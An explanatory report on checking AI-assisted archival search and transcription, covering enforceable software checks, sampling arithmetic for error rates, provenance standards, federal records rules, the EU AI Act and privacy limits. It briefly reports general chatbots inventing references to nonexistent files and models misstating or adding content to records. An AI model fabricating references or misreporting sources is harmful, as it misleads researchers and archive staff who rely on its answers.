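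The ICRC notice goes too far when it warns that generative AI tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. ArchiveLens declined all 50 questions that its records couldn't answer, and other systems decline at least some of the time. The warning fits a general chatbot that generates a reference from memory much better than an assistant that searches an archive's own index.

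### What the software can enforce

An archive that runs its own assistant can prevent invented references completely by blocking any identifier that isn't in its catalogue. It has no such control over a public chatbot, so its staff will keep receiving requests for imaginary files. The same division between fixed rules and judgement applies to the other uses of provenance:

| Aim | What software can enforce | What depends on the model or reader |
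|---|---|---|
| Search the right period | Exclude records with other dates | Recognising a date that the question only implies |
| Avoid cancelled figures | Exclude versions marked as superseded | Realising that a question is about the earlier version |
| Resolve a conflict between records | Count copies of one original as one source | Deciding which original to rely on |
| Support each claim | Require a reference to a record that the search returned | Stating only what that record supports |
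| Let readers check | Show the relevant part of the scan | Looking at it and noticing a mismatch |

Everything in the middle column works equally well with a weak model, provided the dates, version labels and links are correct. If a cataloguer has entered a memo's date as 1947 instead of 1974, a date filter will exclude the memo every time, whereas a model given the memo might have picked up the correct date typed at the top.

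If the model has to quote its evidence, as in *MuninAI*, software can also check that the quoted words occur in the stored text. This check would not catch the "Depot 11" error, because it compares the quotation with the same faulty transcript.

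## Whether institutions can apply these checks to millions of pages

To find errors in a transcript, somebody has to compare it with the page image. Suppose that this takes five minutes a page. For the three million filmed pages of Uruguay's Berrutti Archive, the total is

$$3{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{5}{60} = 250{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

That is a year of full-time work for about 140 people, or 28 years for a team of five. Staff can check only a small share of such an archive by hand, so how they choose the pages matters a great deal.

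### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that staff count a wrong or missing name, date, sum or instruction as a serious error, and that a share p of the pages has at least one. The chance that n randomly chosen pages have none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

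| Pages checked, all clean | Checking time | Upper bound on error rate | Bad pages still possible among three million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | 1% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 250 hours | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 0.01% | 300 |

The size of the archive hardly affects the bound on its error rate, so 25 hours of work gives a national archive the same assurance as it gives a county record office.

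Few archives will get a clean sample at first. Even the best system in the Berrutti tests lost about 15% of the names, dates and other details that researchers had marked. If 15 of 300 pages have serious errors, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. An archive can conclude from that range that it needs better software.

The formula also assumes that staff notice every serious error on the pages they check. If they notice only half, the bound after 300 apparently clean pages is about 2% instead of 1%. An archive can estimate the share they notice by planting known errors in some transcripts and counting how many staff find.

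Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the three million pages were on 1,500 reels of film and the camera had been out of focus for one whole reel. A random sample of 300 pages would have only an 18% chance of including a page from that reel. Checking one page from every reel would take 125 hours and would almost certainly reveal the blur.

### Errors that a low average hides

A low overall error rate can conceal a very high one on the pages that matter most. Suppose that 2% of an archive's pages are lists of prisoners and that a fifth of those have serious errors, compared with 0.5% of all other pages. The overall rate is

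$$0.02 \times 20\% + 0.98 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.9\%$$

The archive could truthfully report that more than 99% of its pages were free of serious errors even if one list in five had a wrong or missing name. A random sample of 300 pages would include only about six lists. If all six were correct, the error rate for lists could still be as high as 39%.

Staff can solve this by sampling each kind of page separately. Checking 300 lists and 300 other pages takes 50 hours and, if they find no errors, puts an upper bound of about 1% on each group's error rate. To calculate an overall rate, they must weight each result by that group's share of the archive, as in the formula above, so that the extra lists don't distort the average.

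Staff can also check individual details, such as names, dates and sums, instead of whole pages. If software displays each transcribed name beside its place on the scan, one comparison might take ten seconds, and staff could check 9,000 names in 25 hours. If all 9,000 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.03%, though this is a little optimistic because errors tend to cluster on the same pages. Checking names from the transcript misses any that the software skipped, so staff should also pick random spots on the scans and look for the nearest name in the transcript.

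Software can run simple checks on every page. It can flag a file number that isn't in the ministry's register, a date outside the years the file covers, a column that doesn't add up, or a name on which two transcription programs disagree. People then review only the flagged cases. Santa Clara County used a model this way to search its deeds for racial covenants. At five minutes each, the roughly 7,500 deeds it found would take 625 hours to review, compared with 433,000 hours for all 5.2 million pages.

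Sampling is much less useful for estimating how much such a search missed. If the county checked 3,000 unflagged pages and found no covenants, the upper bound on the rate of missed covenants would be 0.1%. But 0.1% of 5.2 million is 5,200 pages, or more than two thirds of the number of deeds found. When the records an institution is looking for are rare, even a large sample that contains none of them can't rule out that the search missed many.

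### What archives and libraries propose

Institutions have so far written more about documenting digital files than about measuring errors in them. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) describes C2PA for G+LAM, a group that the Library of Congress formed in January 2025. The group studies how government, libraries, archives and museums (G+LAM) could use C2PA's signed file histories.

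Murray and Sternfeld (2026) wrote the group's February white paper, *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, for administrators who ask what their organisation should do. They recommend sustained research, collaboration between institutions, pressure on industry for open standards, and quick publication of results, including failures. They state that they did not set out to offer concrete tools or practices, and they propose no sample sizes or acceptable error rates.

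The white paper is more useful in explaining why good provenance records often fail to reach readers. An archive may have an accurate history of a file in its own system, but other platforms often strip the metadata when they copy the file. Murray and Sternfeld also see drawbacks to both adopting new standards and waiting. An institution that adopts a standard has to maintain it and may depend on a vendor whose process its staff don't understand, but if it waits, industry may design the standards without considering archives.

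The more ambitious schemes can demand a lot of institutions. From 2017 to 2019, the University of Surrey, The National Archives in London and other partners tested ARCHANGEL, a system that stored fingerprints of archival files on a blockchain, a ledger that several institutions keep jointly. It could detect tampering, but the video test covered only 256 minutes of material, and every participating institution would need staff and equipment to run the system.

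Institutions can also let AI systems query their catalogues through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data. Corrections to the catalogue then take effect immediately, with no retraining. Murray and Sternfeld found few working examples in early 2026. Individuals using open data had apparently built the ones for the Rijksmuseum and the Smithsonian. Murray and Sternfeld argue that such connections preserve the integrity of the content. However, a model can still misstate a correct catalogue entry.

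*TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft that the US Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI) published for comment in August, is more practical. It has six criteria, such as resistance to tampering and recording AI use. For each, an institution can progress through four levels: planning what it needs, defining how to do it, requiring it consistently, and testing that it works. The highest level does not require an outside authority, and the draft recommends matching tests to the risk and the institution's resources. An institution that doesn't need signatures can use PREMIS, the older standard for recording events in a file's history, instead of C2PA.

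The FADGI draft's labels for AI use may not suit transcripts very well. The draft gives help with transcription and OCR as an example of "AI-assisted" work, the mildest of its three labels, in which AI doesn't intentionally create or substantially alter content. But a vision-language model can add names to a list without anyone intending it, and the transcript could still be labeled "AI-assisted". Readers would learn more from a record of the model, its version and any human review, which the draft recommends separately.

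Smaller archives can start with questionnaires and contracts. The *AI Toolkit for Archives* (Trust in Archives Initiative, 2026), from an initiative that grew out of a 2025 collaboration with associations of moving-image archivists and archival producers, covers provenance, licensing, dealings with technology companies, and terms for describing AI-altered material. *Practical tools for informed AI choices in audiovisual archives* (Bedoya Huerta, 2026) presents the tools as a way to help archives make decisions before expensive provenance systems are widely available. The tools include questions to ask depositors and two licence addenda, one that prohibits AI use and one that allows it with disclosure and approval.

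These tools are for film and sound archives and don't address misread text, but a ministry's archive could easily adapt their questions. It could ask the supplier of a transcript which program made it and whether anyone checked it. Asking takes almost no effort when the transcript arrives, but may be impossible ten years later.

### Two attempts to sign files

SFO Museum, at San Francisco's airport, built and successfully tested software that adds C2PA histories to its images, but doesn't use it in production. In *Asserting claims*, cope (2026) explains that the museum once thought it was too soon to adopt C2PA and now finds it "too hard". C2PA doesn't accept the free certificates that secure websites. The cheapest suitable one he found cost $500 a year, and C2PA might not trust its issuer. The security rules for storing the signing key are also demanding.

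A $500 certificate works out to less than 0.02 cents per page for an archive of three million pages. A large archive would probably spend far more on expertise and secure storage than on the certificate. For a small archive, all three could be too expensive.

The museum publishes a checksum and a signature for each of its embeddings, so anyone who downloads the data can confirm that it hasn't changed. cope points out that nobody can spot-check an embedding by eye, so a damaged or altered one could otherwise go unnoticed. The museum doesn't use C2PA for this because C2PA is designed for media files and doesn't support the data files that hold embeddings. An archive could use checksums and signatures to protect a RAG index in the same way.

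Northwestern University Libraries were at an earlier stage. *2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) describes mock-ups and a list of fields that users would see, including the title, date, creator and a permanent identifier. The team had not yet tested signing, and nobody on campus had generated the kind of certificate it planned to try. The library's repository software also didn't record what it did to files, so part of each file's history was missing before anyone could sign it.

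Neither account measures whether the labels help readers catch mistakes. Both show that the technical work is feasible but slow, even for institutions with specialist staff.

### Whether partial labelling helps

An archive that can't afford signatures could still take three simpler steps:

- Keep the page image.
- Store the position of each word on it, so that software can link every claim in an answer to the relevant lines.
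- Record which program made the transcript, with its version and settings.

These steps require few resources. If a page has 300 words and each word's position takes 8 bytes, the positions for three million pages take about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Some transcription models already produce the positions. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) gives the example of Hunyuan OCR, which lets a reader search for a word and see it highlighted on the page.

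The log is most useful when somebody discovers a fault. The most accurate model in the Berrutti tests would need about five years to transcribe the whole archive on one machine. If the log showed that a faulty version had transcribed only 5% of the pages, the archive could redo those in about three months. Without the log, staff would have to guess which pages to redo.

If some institutions label their files and others don't, readers may come to distrust any file without a label. FADGI notes that social media sites and screenshots often strip a file's history, so a missing history doesn't show that the file is fake.

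A missing label is stronger evidence that a document is fake when more genuine documents have labels. Suppose that 1% of the documents circulating under archives' names are fakes, and that no fake has a valid label. If archives label 10% of genuine documents, an unlabelled document has a 1.1% chance of being fake, barely above the original 1%. If they label 95%, the chance rises to 17%. The system would then work well on average, but most of the documents it made suspect would be genuine records from archives that couldn't afford to join. Those archives could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the collections they don't label, since a missing label isn't evidence of a fake if nothing in the collection is labelled.

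Labels can also make a file look more reliable than it is. Murray and Sternfeld warn that users may treat an automatic provenance signal as an endorsement, especially if no person has reviewed the file.

This argument is strong against a badge that reads "verified" but weak against the three steps above. A note such as "transcribed by software in June 2025, not checked by a person" gives readers a reason for caution, and the link to the image lets them check the transcription. Few readers will click the link, but the archive's own checkers need it to compare a name with the page in ten seconds.

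### What the law requires

US federal agencies have to keep some of the evidence behind AI answers. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026) explains when prompts, outputs and logs count as federal records. Their status depends on what the agency does with them, such as whether staff rely on them in a decision, circulate them or save them in an agency system for official use. Using an AI system doesn't in itself create a record.

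By these tests, the "munchable" labels that the VA's tool gave to contracts would probably have been records if officials relied on them to cancel any. In a NARA example close to archival search, an agency may decide that staff who use AI to find documents for a freedom of information request must keep their prompts in the case file, in case the agency later has to explain its search. Research results that nobody uses are probably not records, and neither is information that stays on an outside company's platform and never enters an agency system.

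Under the retention rules, an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one it used to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. If retrieved passages and draft answers count as intermediary records, an agency could keep a final report and lawfully delete the evidence of where a wrong figure came from. By contrast, an agency needs NARA to approve a specific schedule before it can delete collections of data kept only for training AI. NARA considers copies of agency records used for training likely to be records themselves, and its general schedules don't yet cover these collections.

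This guidance is about keeping evidence and sets no standard for accuracy. NARA's digitization standards set quality requirements only for scanned images and their description. An agency could meet the required resolution, scan every attachment and still build its search index from inaccurate OCR text.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating errors in the text itself. Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some that help courts research facts and law or help authorities decide who gets public benefits. Training, validation and testing data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose, though the article sets no maximum error rate. Developers must also document where the data came from and how they prepared it, and identify gaps that matter for compliance.

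Its effect on archives may be limited. An assistant that helps historians find documents would usually not count as high-risk. The article refers to data for training, validation and testing, so it is unclear how far it covers records that a system only retrieves. A court's AI system might therefore have carefully checked training data and still answer from a badly scanned file. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

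### Pages that staff can't send to outside models

Privacy can rule out the most accurate software. The Berrutti tests excluded commercial models for this reason. NARA (2025) bars its staff from entering classified, personal or other controlled information into its approved generative AI assistant. It also requires a person to review all of the assistant's output, which is practical for a letter or a summary but would be impossible for millions of transcribed pages.

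Using an outside service may also limit an archive's control over the models it trains. Active History reports that when customers train a model on Transkribus, the company keeps the underlying model and the documents used to develop it, and customers can't easily use the model elsewhere. An archive can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers. Some open models are small enough for modest hardware, though a small model may preserve fewer names than a large one.

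An archive could try to send only harmless pages to an outside model and transcribe the rest locally, but software would first have to read every page to identify the sensitive ones. If 300,000 of three million pages were sensitive and a local program recognised 99% of them, the archive would still send out 3,000 pages that it should have kept. That could easily be too many for the files of a dictatorship, which may name living informers and victims.

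Provenance records create privacy risks too. A detailed log may show who scanned a file, when and where. Murray and Sternfeld warn that such details can become harmful if someone combines them across collections or if the law changes. An archive can reduce the risk by recording a staff member's role in the public version of the log and the name in a restricted one. It may have to restrict the page image as well. Most readers could not then check an answer against the original, so the archive would need to check those pages more thoroughly itself.
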